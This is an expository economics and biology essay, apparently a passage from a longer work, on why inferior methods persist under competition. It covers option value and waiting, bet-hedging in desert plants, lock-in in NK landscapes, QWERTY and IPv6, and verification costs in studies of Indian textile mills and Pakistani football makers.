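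*An Equilibrium Model of Investment Under Uncertainty* (Novy-Marx, 2003) uses differences of this kind to reply to Grenadier. For example, the owner of an empty city lot is considering a thirty-storey office tower. To compete, the owner of the fifteen-storey apartment building next door would have to demolish it and give up the rents. The neighbour will not build for now, but a sixty-storey tower might one day justify the loss. Each owner therefore has a period when few others are in a position to build, even in a city with many owners. In the model, firms turn down some profitable projects, and the right to build later can account for more than half of a property's value.

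This reply is convincing for city land, because newcomers cannot create more of it. It is weaker where a new company can start with no existing business to sacrifice, as the new airlines did after 1978.

Even identical firms may avoid racing each other to invest. Steg (2024), in *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, models two firms that can add capacity in small steps. If both expand whenever the price passes a fixed level, they fall into what Steg calls a "preemption trap" and make no profit from any investment. They can do better if that level falls as the larger firm grows. A firm that expands too early then prompts its rival to expand sooner too, which lowers the price for both, so it gains nothing by jumping ahead. The model allows many degrees of patience and doesn't determine which one the firms will settle on.

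Competition can remove the profit from waiting without removing the delay. In Steg's trap, firms still wait until the price is β/(β − 1) times the level that would cover their costs if it lasted for ever. With a 10% discount rate, no trend in demand and 20% volatility, capacity that costs 100 has to earn 15.6 a year before any firm adds more, although a steady 10 a year would cover its cost. New capacity stops earnings from rising above 15.6, but they can still fall, so the investment only breaks even on average. *Investment in Competitive Equilibrium* (Leahy, 1993) showed that the investment rule for a firm with no rivals may remain the best one under competition. Pre-emption shortens the delay most when the first to act takes the whole opportunity.

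Many changes are worth just as much to a firm after a rival has made them. If one bookkeeping company closes its archive, the other can still close its own a year later and save the same amount. The second company may even prefer to wait, because it can see whether its rival's customers leave. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, show that when followers benefit from what pioneers do, each firm waits in the hope that the other will go first, and both enter too late. Kirpalani and Madsen (2023), in *Strategic investment evaluation*, study a related temptation to let a rival find out whether a project is any good. So competition can lengthen delay as well as shorten it, and it seems more likely to lengthen it when the change is closing an archive.

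### Keeping inferior variants

Waiting helps only if the company will learn more without acting, and sometimes it can find out whether a new method is better only by trying it. Suppose the present method earns 10 a year, and a new method would earn 15 with a probability of 0.3 and 5 otherwise. The new method earns 8 on average, so a company that always picks the method with the highest expected earnings for the year will never try it. But a year's trial costs 2 on average and brings a 0.3 chance of earning an extra 5 in every later year, which is worth 0.3 × 5/0.1 = 15 at a 10% discount rate. If the company can easily go back to the old method, uncertainty is therefore a reason to try the new one.

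James March called this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation in a 1991 paper on how organisations learn. Exploitation means refining what already works, and exploration means trying things that may not. The returns from exploration are later and less certain, so March expected organisations that learn from results to drift towards exploitation, which helps them at first but harms them in the long run. Fierce competition could strengthen this tendency by shortening the time firms expect to survive. If the company expects to survive only one year after the trial, the possible gain shrinks to 0.3 × 5/1.1, or about 1.4, and the trial is no longer worth its cost.

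In one of March's simulations, the members of an organisation gradually adopted its official beliefs, while the organisation revised those beliefs to match the members who had been right most often. The organisation ended up knowing more when its members learned slowly, because fast learners gave up their unusual beliefs before anyone could discover which were correct.

Biologists call a similar pattern bet-hedging, in which a lineage's success is lower on average but varies less. In a hypothetical desert plant, a seed that sprouts leaves five seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, a seed that stays dormant in the soil always survives, and wet and dry years are equally common. If all the seeds sprout, the lineage multiplies by 2.5 a year on average but dies out in the first dry year. If three-eighths sprout, it multiplies by 2.5 in wet years and by 0.625 in dry ones. Over the long run,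 it multiplies by √(2.5 × 0.625) = 1.25 a year, the highest rate for any fraction.

In any wet year, dormant seeds do worse than those that germinate, leaving one seed each instead of five. Real plants seem to hedge by leaving some seeds dormant. Lawrence Venable found in 2007 that among annual plants of the Sonoran Desert, species whose success varied more from year to year left more of their seeds dormant. Some bacteria also hedge, with a few cells that stop growing and survive an antibiotic that kills their genetically identical neighbours.

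Variety across an industry, however, doesn't protect a company's owners the way dormant seeds protect a plant's lineage. When a plant's sprouted seeds die in a drought, its dormant seeds carry on the same genes, but when a company with an unusual method fails, its owners gain nothing from a competitor's survival. Variety may therefore be useful to the whole industry without any company having a reason to pay for it. A single company can hedge by running several methods at once if it has spare resources, and it will choose methods that might one day earn money. The archive would count as such a hedge only if it could earn money under some foreseeable conditions.

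### Whether waiting is a failure to adapt

A company that puts off a profitable purchase and a plant that keeps its seeds in the ground both follow a rule that beats acting at once across the whole range of conditions they may face, even though they look badly adapted to today's conditions. Selection over many years would favour this rule, even if selection in most single years favoured those that broke it. A population at competitive equilibrium can therefore still contain much delay and many variants that look inferior.

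Delay can also come from plain sluggishness, so this argument needs a test. Delay that results from good judgement should shrink when uncertainty falls, whereas sluggishness should not. The British companies pass this test reasonably well. The most informative variation in uncertainty was over time within a single company, so the result is hard to explain by some firms being permanently slower than others. The desert plants pass a similar test across species. Neither result shows that the amount of delay is right, and people may well wait too little. In the laboratory, subjects without rivals mostly invested earlier than is optimal in theory, although *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options* (Oprea, Friedman and Anderson, 2007) found that they came close to the best policy when the optimal premium was small.

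Waiting can save a valued trait or only delay its loss, depending on what the news turns out to be. Suppose a hundred companies could each close an archive on the same terms as the invoice machines, at a cost of 100 and for a saving of either 15 or 5 a year. If they had to decide today, all of them would close their archives. If they wait a year to learn what the saving will be, about fifty close them and the rest keep them for good, because closing would not pay. For the archives that do close, waiting only postpones the loss, and only for as long as new uncertainty keeps arising.

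## Lock-in: when a change pays only if other things change too

Even when there is no more information to wait for, a company may keep a method long after everyone knows of a better one, because the better one would pay only if something else changed too. This is lock-in. The obstacle may be inside the company, as when new software is useless until the staff have learned to use it. It may also be what other people use, as when a company would rather send electronic invoices but its customers accept only paper. A company that has built its procedures around one AI model, which its partners also use, faces both obstacles to switching.

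Under lock-in, a complete change would bring a net benefit, but nobody gains by making only part of it. This differs from a switching cost, which is the cost of moving from one option to another, such as retraining staff or converting records. If new software would save a company 100 but moving to it costs 150, the company is right to keep the old software.

Weak selection, inertia and uncertainty mostly delay a population's approach to equilibrium, whereas lock-in can leave it at an inferior one. A population is at competitive equilibrium if no variant within reach could spread, even though everyone might do better under some other arrangement. Where several such equilibria exist, predicting which traits will survive requires knowing where the population started as well as how strong the competition is.

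### Parts that depend on one another

Biologists picture this problem as a fitness landscape, which Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Each possible design is a point on a map, designs that differ in a single part are neighbours, and height represents fitness. Selection among small changes moves a population uphill until it reaches a peak, a design that is fitter than all its neighbours. The population stops there even if there is a much higher peak elsewhere.

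Kauffman, Levin and Weinberger turned the picture into a model in the late 1980s. In their NK model, a design has N parts, each with two possible forms. A part's contribution to fitness depends on its own form and on the forms of K other parts, and the design's fitness is the average of these contributions. Researchers usually draw the contributions at random to isolate the effect of the amount of interdependence.

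Suppose the bookkeeping company has three parts. Its records are on paper or in a database, its staff are clerks or programmers, and it charges by the hour or a fixed fee. Each part depends on both of the others, so N is 3 and K is 2. Programmers have little to do if the records are on paper, and a fixed fee loses money while the work is slow. The contributions in this table are invented.

| Parts in their new form | Contribution of each new part | Contribution of each old part | Average fitness |
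|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6 | 6 |
| One | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Two | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 9 | – | 9 |

Any single change lowers the company's fitness from 6 to 4, a second lowers it to 3, and only the third raises it above 6. A company that tries one change at a time and keeps each one only if it improves results will stay at 6 for ever.

If K is zero, the company can improve each part without affecting the rest, so there is a single peak, which it reaches in at most N changes. If every part depends on every other, changing one part gives the design a new fitness unrelated to the old one. A design is then a peak if it beats its N neighbours, which has a probability of 1/(N + 1). With three parts, the eight possible designs have two peaks on average, as in the example. With 20 parts, there are about a million designs and some 50,000 peaks. *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (2025)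 notes that the number of peaks grows exponentially with N.

Interdependence also makes better designs possible. In the version of the model that *On Sexual Selection* (2021) uses, the best design has a fitness of about 0.66 when K is zero, and a moderate K creates more peaks and higher ones. A company whose parts suit one another can do better than one whose parts are independent, but it also gets stuck more easily.

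Daniel Levinthal applied the model to organisations in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997). His simulated organisations improved through small changes while selection acted on the population. Where there were several peaks, an organisation's initial form had a lasting effect because it influenced which peak the organisation reached. The same happens in the bookkeeping example if companies always make the best single change available. Those founded with no more than one new part end up at 6, and those founded with two or three end up at 9. Selection between companies can then favour the second group, but only if someone has founded such a company.

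Levinthal also found that tightly coupled organisations in his simulation, whose parts depend heavily on one another, often failed when the environment changed. Those that survived had usually managed a "reorientation". Loosely coupled organisations needed this less because they could adapt piece by piece. Hannan and Freeman's theory treats a large reorganisation as a danger to weigh against a possible gain, but a tightly coupled organisation in Levinthal's simulation may have no safer choice when its current form becomes less fit.

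### Evolution without a direct route

Organisms cannot plan to change several things at once. If a new ability requires three rare mutations, and cells with only one or two of them die, the ability will hardly ever appear, because all three mutations must occur together. Bacteria seldom become resistant to two antibiotics at once for the same reason. A population will acquire the ability sooner if some of the mutations happen to be useful for other reasons, or are at least harmless.

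Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor in 1988. They get a small daily ration of glucose in a liquid that also contains plenty of citrate. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, so a cell that could would have a large supply of food to itself. Cells in one population began feeding on citrate after 15 years, or about 31,500 generations. The other eleven populations still had not after 30 years (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*).

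The cells needed other mutations before they could evolve citrate use. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski showed this in 2008 by restarting evolution from frozen samples of the successful population. Citrate use evolved again only from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015) report in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* that one of the earlier mutations made an enzyme called citrate synthase more active. This helped cells live on acetate, a waste product of their usual diet, and helped the first weak citrate users avoid dying out. Once their descendants had become good at using citrate, the same mutation was harmful. New mutations then reduced the enzyme's activity to below its original level, so comparing only the first and last cells would not show that higher activity had ever been useful.

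Leon and colleagues link the long delay partly to competition. A weak new ability cannot spread while rival cells are still making larger gains in other ways, so this one could spread only after those gains had become scarce. With only one success in twelve populations, nobody can say whether 31,500 generations was an unusually long or short wait.

The way a body grows can also tie its parts together. The recurrent laryngeal nerve connects the brain to the voice box. On the left side, it runs down the neck into the chest, passes under the aorta (the main artery from the heart), and climbs back up the neck. In a giraffe, this detour is several metres long, although the brain and voice box are close together. In fish, the corresponding nerve runs fairly directly behind an artery to one of the gills. In a mammal embryo, the nerve still forms behind the matching artery while both are near the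 throat. As the neck lengthens and the heart moves down into the chest, the artery drags the nerve with it.

In fewer than one person in a hundred, the nerve on the right side goes straight to the voice box because the artery it would have looped around has developed in the wrong place. Most of these people notice nothing, but the misplaced artery sometimes presses on the gullet and makes swallowing difficult. Biologists call this kind of limit a developmental constraint. A genetic correlation between two traits usually only slows their response to selection, whereas a developmental constraint can prevent the variant that selection would favour from appearing on its own. The nerve is a clear example of such constraints but poor evidence of their strength, because a few extra metres of nerve may do a giraffe so little harm that there was hardly any selection against them.

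### Firms built around an old product

In one industry, leading firms repeatedly failed to cross these gaps, even though their ability to plan should have made it easier. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, studied makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Several generations of aligner were architectural innovations, which link existing components in a new way but leave the components themselves largely unchanged. Such changes look minor, yet each new generation had a different market leader.

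A firm that has made one kind of machine for years tends to divide its engineers into teams that match the machine's components. The teams learn whom to ask about what, and stop discussing any connection between components that never causes trouble. If the connections then change, much of this knowledge becomes useless or misleading. The firm may not notice, because each team still understands its own component.

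Kasper Instruments, for example, was a leading maker of aligners that pressed the stencil carrying the pattern against the wafer. Its engineers examined a Canon machine that held the two slightly apart, and mistook it for a copy of their own. The components were similar, but the gap made accuracy depend much more on how the components worked together. Kasper could not have caught up by improving one component at a time.

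The camera maker Polaroid, by contrast, saw that its technology was changing. Polaroid led the market for instant photography, and its sales grew by 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s, according to Davies's MIT course *Technology & Strategy*. It made its money from film, as a razor company does from blades. It began research on digital imaging in 1981 and had a prototype of a good digital camera by 1992, but it did not sell one until 1996, and it went bankrupt in 2001.

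In *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, Tripsas and Gavetti (2000) attribute the delay to senior managers' beliefs about their business. A digital camera uses no film, so Polaroid would have had to earn its profit on the camera itself, and its factories and sales staff were not set up for that. Managers kept looking for a digital product that used a consumable like film. As in the bookkeeping example, Polaroid had changed one of three parts, and the old arrangement still looked better than changing a second.

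Polaroid's failure is weak evidence about how much managers' beliefs matter, because its factories and sales force might have held it back under any management. Change was possible, though, since Fujifilm also depended on film and survived by moving into medical equipment, cosmetics and materials for screens.

### When the best choice depends on other users

Lock-in can also arise among people who can easily change anything of their own. The economist Brian Arthur showed how in a 1983 working paper, later published in a journal as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the working paper, it went through 14 rewrites in six years before a journal accepted it.

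In the model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B, which they then keep. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose each person values their favourite by 2 more than the other, and each earlier user of a technology adds 0.1 to its value, perhaps because its makers learn from experience. If nA people already use A and nB use B, a newcomer who prefers B compares 2 + 0.1 × nB with 0.1 × nA. That person will choose A if

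nA − nB > 2/0.1 = 20

Once A is more than 20 users ahead, every new user chooses it, so its lead grows and B never gains another user. The same happens in reverse if B gets ahead.

Before that point, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. If people choose their favourite when both technologies are worth the same to them, the market locks in when the lead reaches 21, which takes an average of 21², or 441, arrivals. Each technology is equally likely to win. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* shows that stronger preferences delay lock-in, because the critical lead is the strength of preference divided by the gain per user.

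Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, assumes that people are rational and know everything about the versions on offer when they choose, so nobody in the model makes a mistake. Even so, an observer who knows all their preferences cannot predict the winner, which may depend on who happened to arrive early. Lock-in also requires the benefit from other users to keep growing. If it levelled off at 1.5, it could never outweigh a preference of 2, and both technologies would survive. If each new user made a technology worse, as when each new dam has to use a poorer site, people would turn to whichever technology had fewer users.

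The harm is easiest to see when a better technology arrives late. Suppose 900 people use A, each current user adds 0.1 to its value for the others, and personal favourites no longer matter. A new technology, C, is worth 30 more than A with the same number of users. If everyone switched to C, each person would get 120 instead of 90. But the first person to switch would get only about 30, so nobody switches.

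If more than 300 people moved together, C would be better than A for everyone, and the rest would follow. The first 300 would be worse off only until the rest followed. A switching cost of 10 per person would raise the threshold to 350. A subsidy of 50 per mover would have no effect, while one slightly above 60 would move everyone. Arthur likewise concluded that small subsidies will not revive a technology that has lost, and that large ones will drive out its rival.

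### The dispute over QWERTY

The QWERTY typewriter keyboard is the best-known example of lock-in. According to Arthur's working paper, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 so that the type bars of an early typewriter would jam less often. Typewriters later stopped jamming, but the layout stayed.

In 1985, the economic historian Paul David explained QWERTY's survival in much the same way as Arthur. Employers bought QWERTY typewriters because typists knew the layout, and typists learned the layout because employers had the machines. August Dvorak had designed an alternative in the 1930s. David reported that in US Navy experiments in the 1940s, Dvorak's layout was so much faster that retraining a group of typists paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

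Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that there was little good evidence that Dvorak's layout was better. The Navy had not compared similar groups of typists, and Dvorak, who owned the patent, was serving in the Navy and may have taken part in the tests. In a 1956 government study, typists retrained on Dvorak's layout needed about 100 hours to regain their old speed, and then improved less than colleagues who had extra training on QWERTY. Later laboratory studies mostly found an advantage of a few per cent for Dvorak's layout. Liebowitz and Margolis added that if the gain had been large, a typewriter company or a big employer could have made money by retraining typists.

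Whether retraining is worthwhile depends heavily on how much faster it makes the typist. If retraining takes 100 hours and makes a typist 5% faster, the typist needs 2,000 hours of typing to recover the time, or about a year in a full-time job. If the new layout is 35% faster, a figure that Arthur repeats, about 290 hours are enough. With a 5% gain, an older typist would be right not to retrain, and lock-in wouldn't be needed to explain that choice.

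Anyone can now change a computer keyboard's layout in a few seconds, so typists no longer depend on what others choose, except when they use other people's machines. Yet nearly all of them have stayed with QWERTY. We would expect this if the remaining obstacle is the effort of learning a new layout and the gain is small, so Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the stronger argument about keyboards.

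Their evidence does not count against the mechanism. Railway gauges are a clearer example of it. The encyclopedia article *path dependence* explains that a railway gains more from using a particular track width when more of the lines it connects to use the same width. Where two widths meet, travellers cannot solve the problem by practising.

### The move to IPv6

The internet is still moving from the protocol IPv4 to its successor, IPv6, a change its engineers agreed was necessary decades ago. IPv4, in use since 1983, has about 4.3 billion addresses, far fewer than the number of devices now online. IPv6 has more than anyone could use. Engineers published the first complete IPv6 specification in December 1998, and the central stock of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in early 2011.

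The share of Google's users reaching its services over IPv6 first passed half on 28 March 2026, at 50.1%, according to *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026). France was at 73% and Spain at 10%. APNIC, which hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, estimated the worldwide share at 42% in April. Its figure is probably lower because it weights each country by its number of internet users, as APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) explains. Adoption is lower among websites, at 31.5% according to W3Techs' *IPv6 popularity broken down by Ranking*.

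A machine that has only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv4. Everyone therefore has to run both protocols before anyone can safely drop the old one (Huston, *IPv6*, 2026). Early adopters paid for a second system and got almost nothing for it. Application developers, computer makers and internet providers also had reason to wait for one another for years, as APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024) describes. Developers saw no point in supporting IPv6 if computers did not have it, computer makers saw none if providers did not offer it, and providers saw none if no applications used it.

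Meanwhile, providers put off the problem by using network address translation (NAT), which lets many devices share one IPv4 address. By 2024, each address served about seven devices on average. A provider can install NAT without waiting for anybody else, and its use made the switch to IPv6, which does require coordination, less urgent.

The log odds of IPv6 adoption have grown more slowly as it has spread, although adoption should speed up if every new user makes IPv6 more attractive to the rest, as in Arthur's model. By APNIC's figures, the share of users with IPv6 rose from 0.5% in 2012 to 17.4% at the start of 2018. The log odds grew by about 0.62 a year over that period, but by only about 0.15 a year from then until April 2026. One reason may be that the networks with the most to gain moved first. But a company that hasn't adopted IPv6 also loses hardly any users, however many have it,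 because most of them can still use IPv4. In 2024, APNIC extended the recent trend in a straight line, which reached 100% in late 2045.

### How lock-in ends

New companies are the most reliable way to overcome an obstacle that lies inside existing ones. A newcomer can open with a database, programmers and a fixed fee, and never pass through the dip. Newcomers have had some of the same effect on the internet. APNIC notes that older providers wanted a return on the IPv4 networks they had already paid for, whereas Reliance Jio, a newer mobile operator in India, built its network around IPv6. But a newcomer still has to work with what its customers and partners use, so a provider that could reach only the IPv6 half of the internet would attract few subscribers.

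A converter, a device or program that lets users of one technology deal with users of another, makes such a provider possible. In November 2026 Google began to offer computing clusters whose machines have only IPv6 addresses, with translators for reaching older systems. *Google adds single-stack IPv6 to Kubernetes Engine* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that large AI deployments can run out of private IPv4 addresses before they run out of computing power or electricity. With a good converter, an agent can move first without losing contact with everyone else. Converters can also keep an old technology in use, as NAT has done for IPv4.

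In a coordinated switch, everyone changes at once, so nobody has to go first. Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on one morning in September 1967, which no driver could have done alone. On 1 January 1983, every computer on the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, changed from an earlier protocol to the one in use today. The network was small and the US government ran it. Huston considers such a switch impossible now, because nobody is in charge of the internet.

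Coordination is easier when a few large organisations decide for many small ones. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* reports that 54% of 5.3 million website hosts supported both IPv4 and IPv6 in August 2026, up from 41% in January 2022. Much of the increase came from hosting and cloud companies that switched IPv6 on for their customers, many of whom made no decision about it.

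Finally, a new technology may be so much better that it is worth changing everything, or going first. In the example with 900 users, C would need an advantage of more than 90 instead of 30. Computers had such an advantage over typewriters, so offices bought new machines, retrained staff and reorganised their files. They kept the QWERTY keyboard because computers didn't require them to give it up.

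Lock-in can also protect a valued practice, if the practice pays more when others keep it too. Suppose ten bookkeeping companies each have a sound archive and lend recordings to one another. An archive costs its owner 3 a year and brings in 0.5 for every other company that has one. With nine partners it brings in 4.5, so no company wants to close its archive. If four companies close theirs for some unrelated reason, each remaining archive has five partners and brings in only 2.5, less than it costs, so the other six close as well. After that, no company can profitably reopen an archive alone. Dependence on other people's choices can therefore protect a practice for a long time, then make its loss sudden and hard to reverse.

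### Whether foresight would be enough

An agent that can see a higher peak can often reach it by accepting temporary losses. If the bookkeeping company spends a year with one new part and a year with two, it earns 2 less than before in the first year and 3 less in the second. From the third year it earns 3 more than before, so it recovers the loss in less than two years. It needs only an accurate forecast and enough money to last until then. A company that could change all three parts overnight would need only the forecast, because it would avoid the two years of losses.

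Finding the right combination is harder. A company with 20 parts, each with two options, has 20 possible single changes, 190 pairs, 1,140 sets of three, and over a million designs. Working out whether an NK landscape contains a design above a given fitness is NP-complete if K is 2 or more, according to *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013). This means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. However, the result concerns the hardest cases, and a company only needs a better design than its rivals have. Greater foresight should therefore free agents from many internal traps, but leave them in some that nobody knows how to escape. An agent can also foresee a new technology correctly and still misjudge which of its own parts will have to change with it, as Polaroid's managers did.

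Foresight helps much less when people depend on one another's choices. All 900 users of A may understand that everyone would gain by moving to C, and each would still be right not to go first. Arthur found that rational expectations about later users' choices can even strengthen lock-in, because people who expect A to win have a reason to choose it before it has built up a lead. Arthur had written earlier that such expectations, "even if founded on very little, can become self-fulfilling".

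The same reasoning could work in favour of C if everyone expected everyone else to move, but the users have no reason to expect that. A binding promise to move if at least 350 others make the same promise could give them one. Signers lose nothing if too few people join, and everyone ends up better off if enough do. But each signer has to be able to tell whether the other promises are binding.

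## Verification costs: when nobody can cheaply tell whether a change is an improvement

A verification cost is the cost of finding out whether a change, product or promise is as good as it appears, such as a lawyer's fee for checking whether a promise is binding. Paying the lawyer gets an answer now, whereas the company considering invoice machines could only wait for one.

If the bookkeeping company thinks of a new way to match payments to invoices, it first has to check whether the new way is better. It may then have to prove this to customers, lenders or its own staff, who know less about the method and have good reason to doubt a sales pitch.

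### What a test is worth

Suppose the new way of matching payments has a 0.3 probability of gaining the company 5 and otherwise loses it 3. Adopting it untested brings in 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so a company that cannot test it will leave things as they are. With a perfect test, the company would adopt the change only when it works, which brings in 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 on average before the cost of the test. The test is therefore worth buying only if it costs less than 1.5. If it costs 2, companies won't buy it and will miss the improvement even when it exists, so an outside observer can't distinguish them from companies that have no improvements left to find.

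Expensive tests can also cause too much change. If the chance of success is 0.5, adopting a change blindly earns 1 on average, while testing it first earns 2.5 minus the cost of the test. The test is again worth up to 1.5, but a company that finds it too expensive now adopts the change untested, and half of such changes do harm.

An unreliable test is worth less than a perfect one. If the test gives the wrong answer one time in five, the original change brings in 0.3 × 0.8 × 5 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.78, about half as much as with a perfect test. A test that is wrong more than about 42% of the time is worth nothing.

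Having more ideas helps only if a large enough share of them are good. If each test costs 1 and 30% of ideas work, the company spends an average of 3.3 on tests to find an improvement worth 5. If a machine supplies a hundred times as many ideas but only one in ten works, the company spends an average of 10 to find each improvement, which is more than the improvement is worth.

Small improvements are especially hard to see in a company's accounts. Suppose a method cuts costs by 1%, while monthly costs vary by about 10% for unrelated reasons. To estimate the difference with a standard error of half a percentage point, the company would need 800 months of results from each method. Counting mistakes per thousand invoices might show within an afternoon whether the method is better. Much of the skill in making improvements easier to verify is finding a measure that the change affects more directly.

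Proving an improvement to somebody else can cost more than making it. Suppose a more accurate method costs a company $1 a year per customer, and each customer would pay $4 a year more if they believed it was more accurate. The company would gain $3 per customer before the cost of proof. If each customer needs a separate audit that costs $5 a year, the company will not adopt the method. If one audit convinces ten customers, it costs $0.50 for each, and the method is profitable. Buyers who cannot judge quality may also fail to notice when a seller reduces it, so verification costs can allow products to get worse as well as hold back improvements.

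### Management advice for Indian textile mills

In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) tested whether better management would make large Indian textile firms more productive, and investigated why the firms had not already adopted it. The work took place between 2008 and 2010 and involved 28 plants in 17 firms that made woven cotton cloth (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018, *Do Management Interventions Last?*). A leading global consulting company diagnosed the weaknesses of every plant in the experiment. Randomly chosen treatment plants also got free help carrying out the recommendations, while the control plants got only the diagnosis.

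Productivity in the treatment plants rose by 17% in the first year, though the exact size of the gain is uncertain, since Bloom and colleagues' 2011 draft put it at 11%. The Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of business experiments, records that quality defects fell by about a third, inventory fell by about a sixth and output rose by 9.4%. Annual profits rose by about $325,000. At full price the consulting would have cost around $250,000, so it would have paid for itself in roughly nine months. Within three years, the treated firms had opened more plants.

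Bloom and colleagues concluded that the main barrier was a lack of information. According to *Does Management Matter?*, NBER's summary of the research, many firms had not heard of the practices or did not see how they would help. Only the second problem is a verification cost, because a manager must have heard of a practice, such as daily quality meetings, before doubting that it is worth the time.

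The control plants had learned from the diagnosis what to change, so ignorance that the practices existed can't explain why they typically did not adopt the more complex ones, such as daily quality meetings, formal monitoring and clearly defined roles. The managers may have been unconvinced, which would be a verification problem, or they may have believed the consultants but not known how to make the changes. The help that treatment plants received would have solved either problem, so the experiment does not show which mattered more.

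Competition had not driven out the badly managed firms, apparently because limits on managers' time kept better firms from taking over their business. Managers' time may be limited partly because performance is hard to check. A director who could easily tell whether a distant plant was running well would not have to spend so much time there.

When Bloom and colleagues (2020) returned nine years after the experiment, the original treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they still used significantly more of them than the control plants. The two most common reasons for dropping a practice were that managers had left and that directors lacked time. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, the treated firms had about 27% more looms per employee than the control firms. They had more looms and fewer workers, but neither difference was statistically significant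 on its own, as Bloom and colleagues acknowledge, so the 27% figure is weaker evidence than the first-year results.

Many of the practices had spread to other plants in the same firms, but few had spread to other firms in the study. Verification costs could explain this difference. A director can inspect the accounts of both plants and ask the managers what happened, while a rival sees only that a competitor seems to be doing well, which could have many causes. But directors can also order their own plants to copy a practice, so the pattern would probably appear even if verification were easy.

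### A better cutting tool that hardly anyone used

Most footballs have 20 hexagonal panels and 12 pentagonal ones. Factories in Sialkot, Pakistan, which make about 30 million balls a year, cut the panels from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die, pressed down like a pastry cutter. Hexagons fit together neatly, but pentagons leave gaps, so cutters typically wasted 20% to 24% of each sheet they used for pentagons.

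Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, describe how they invented a better die for cutting pentagons. They had paid a consultant $4,125 to find an improvement, without success. Then one of them watched a YouTube video of a Chinese factory where a press cut pentagons in a different pattern. A die based on that pattern let a cutter get 272 pentagons from a sheet that had previously yielded about 250. This lowered a typical firm's total costs by about 1%, in an industry with profit margins of around 8%. The median firm would recover the full cost of switching in 43 days.

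In May 2012, the researchers gave 35 randomly chosen firms the die and a half-hour demonstration. They gave another 18 firms $300 in cash and 79 firms nothing. They expected the firms with the die to start using it quickly, and planned to study how it spread to the others. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with it. One of the 79 firms that were given nothing had too. It was among the largest firms in the city and had bought 32 of the dies itself, so the tool evidently worked.

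The researchers asked 18 of the firms that were not using the die why not, and ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to work with it. More than 90% of the firms paid cutters a fixed amount per piece. The new die slowed cutters down, at least at first, and the saving in leather went to the owner. In later tests, cutters took an average of 2 minutes 52 seconds per sheet with the new die, compared with 2 minutes 15 seconds with the old one. Owners could easily have compensated them, since even doubling cutters' pay for the time they spent on pentagons would have raised a typical firm's costs by only 0.15%. The large firm that had bought 32 dies paid its cutters a monthly salary and a bonus.

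Some cutters misled their employers. One owner told the researchers that the new die produced only two to four extra pentagons per sheet. His cutter privately admitted that he got 10 to 12, but repeated the lower figure when the owner came in. The owner asked him to cut a sheet on the spot, counted 275 pentagons, and later adopted the die.

That conversation took place during a second experiment, which began in September 2013 with the 31 of the original 35 firms that were still making footballs. The researchers reminded all of them about the die and offered another demonstration. In 15 randomly chosen firms, they also explained the conflict over pay to the owner and offered bonuses to one cutter and one printer, whose work the new pattern affected slightly. The bonuses were $150 for the cutter and $120 for the printer, about a month's earnings for each. To earn them, the workers had to show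 the owner within a month that they could use the new pattern well.

Two firms in the bonus group and three in the comparison group were already using the die. Of the 13 others in the bonus group, five adopted it within six months. None of the 13 others in the comparison group did, though one adopted it later. The offer raised the chance that a firm used the die by an estimated 32 percentage points at first, and by 27 points about a year later. With so few firms, a difference this large could easily arise by chance, so Atkin and colleagues compared the result with what every possible random draw would have produced. No draw would have produced a larger effect in the first months, but about 6% would have after a year.

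The bonuses probably did more than cover training and other start-up costs. If those costs had been the only obstacle, most firms that turned down the die would have had to face interest rates above 13% a month, but owners reported rates between 9% and 25% a year.

Atkin and colleagues use a model to explain why owners listened to employees who had a reason to lie. In the model, a cutter knows more than the owner about a new tool. Both want a faster tool, and neither wants one that is slower and saves no material. They disagree only about tools that are slower but save material. An owner who has seen few such tools generally does well to take the cutter's advice. An earlier die, introduced in 1994, cut two pentagons at once and made cutters faster. All 14 owners who remembered how quickly they adopted it said they did so within six months, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance.

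The experiment is good evidence that conflicts inside a firm can block an improvement, but verification cost only partly explains the result. Any owner could have checked the die by watching a cutter for three minutes. Some owners may not have known what the die could do and relied on a biased report because they did not think to check. Others may have known that it worked but been unable to get anyone to use it. The bonus solved both problems, and Atkin and colleagues accept that other models of conflict between owners and workers would predict similar results.

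### Why known practices fail to spread

Productivity differences persist even when competition is strong and the better methods are not secret. *What Do Managers Do?* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) cites a study of 41 units of one American food company, which made nearly identical products with much the same technology. After the researchers adjusted for local wages, equipment age, product quality and other differences, the best unit was still twice as productive as the worst.

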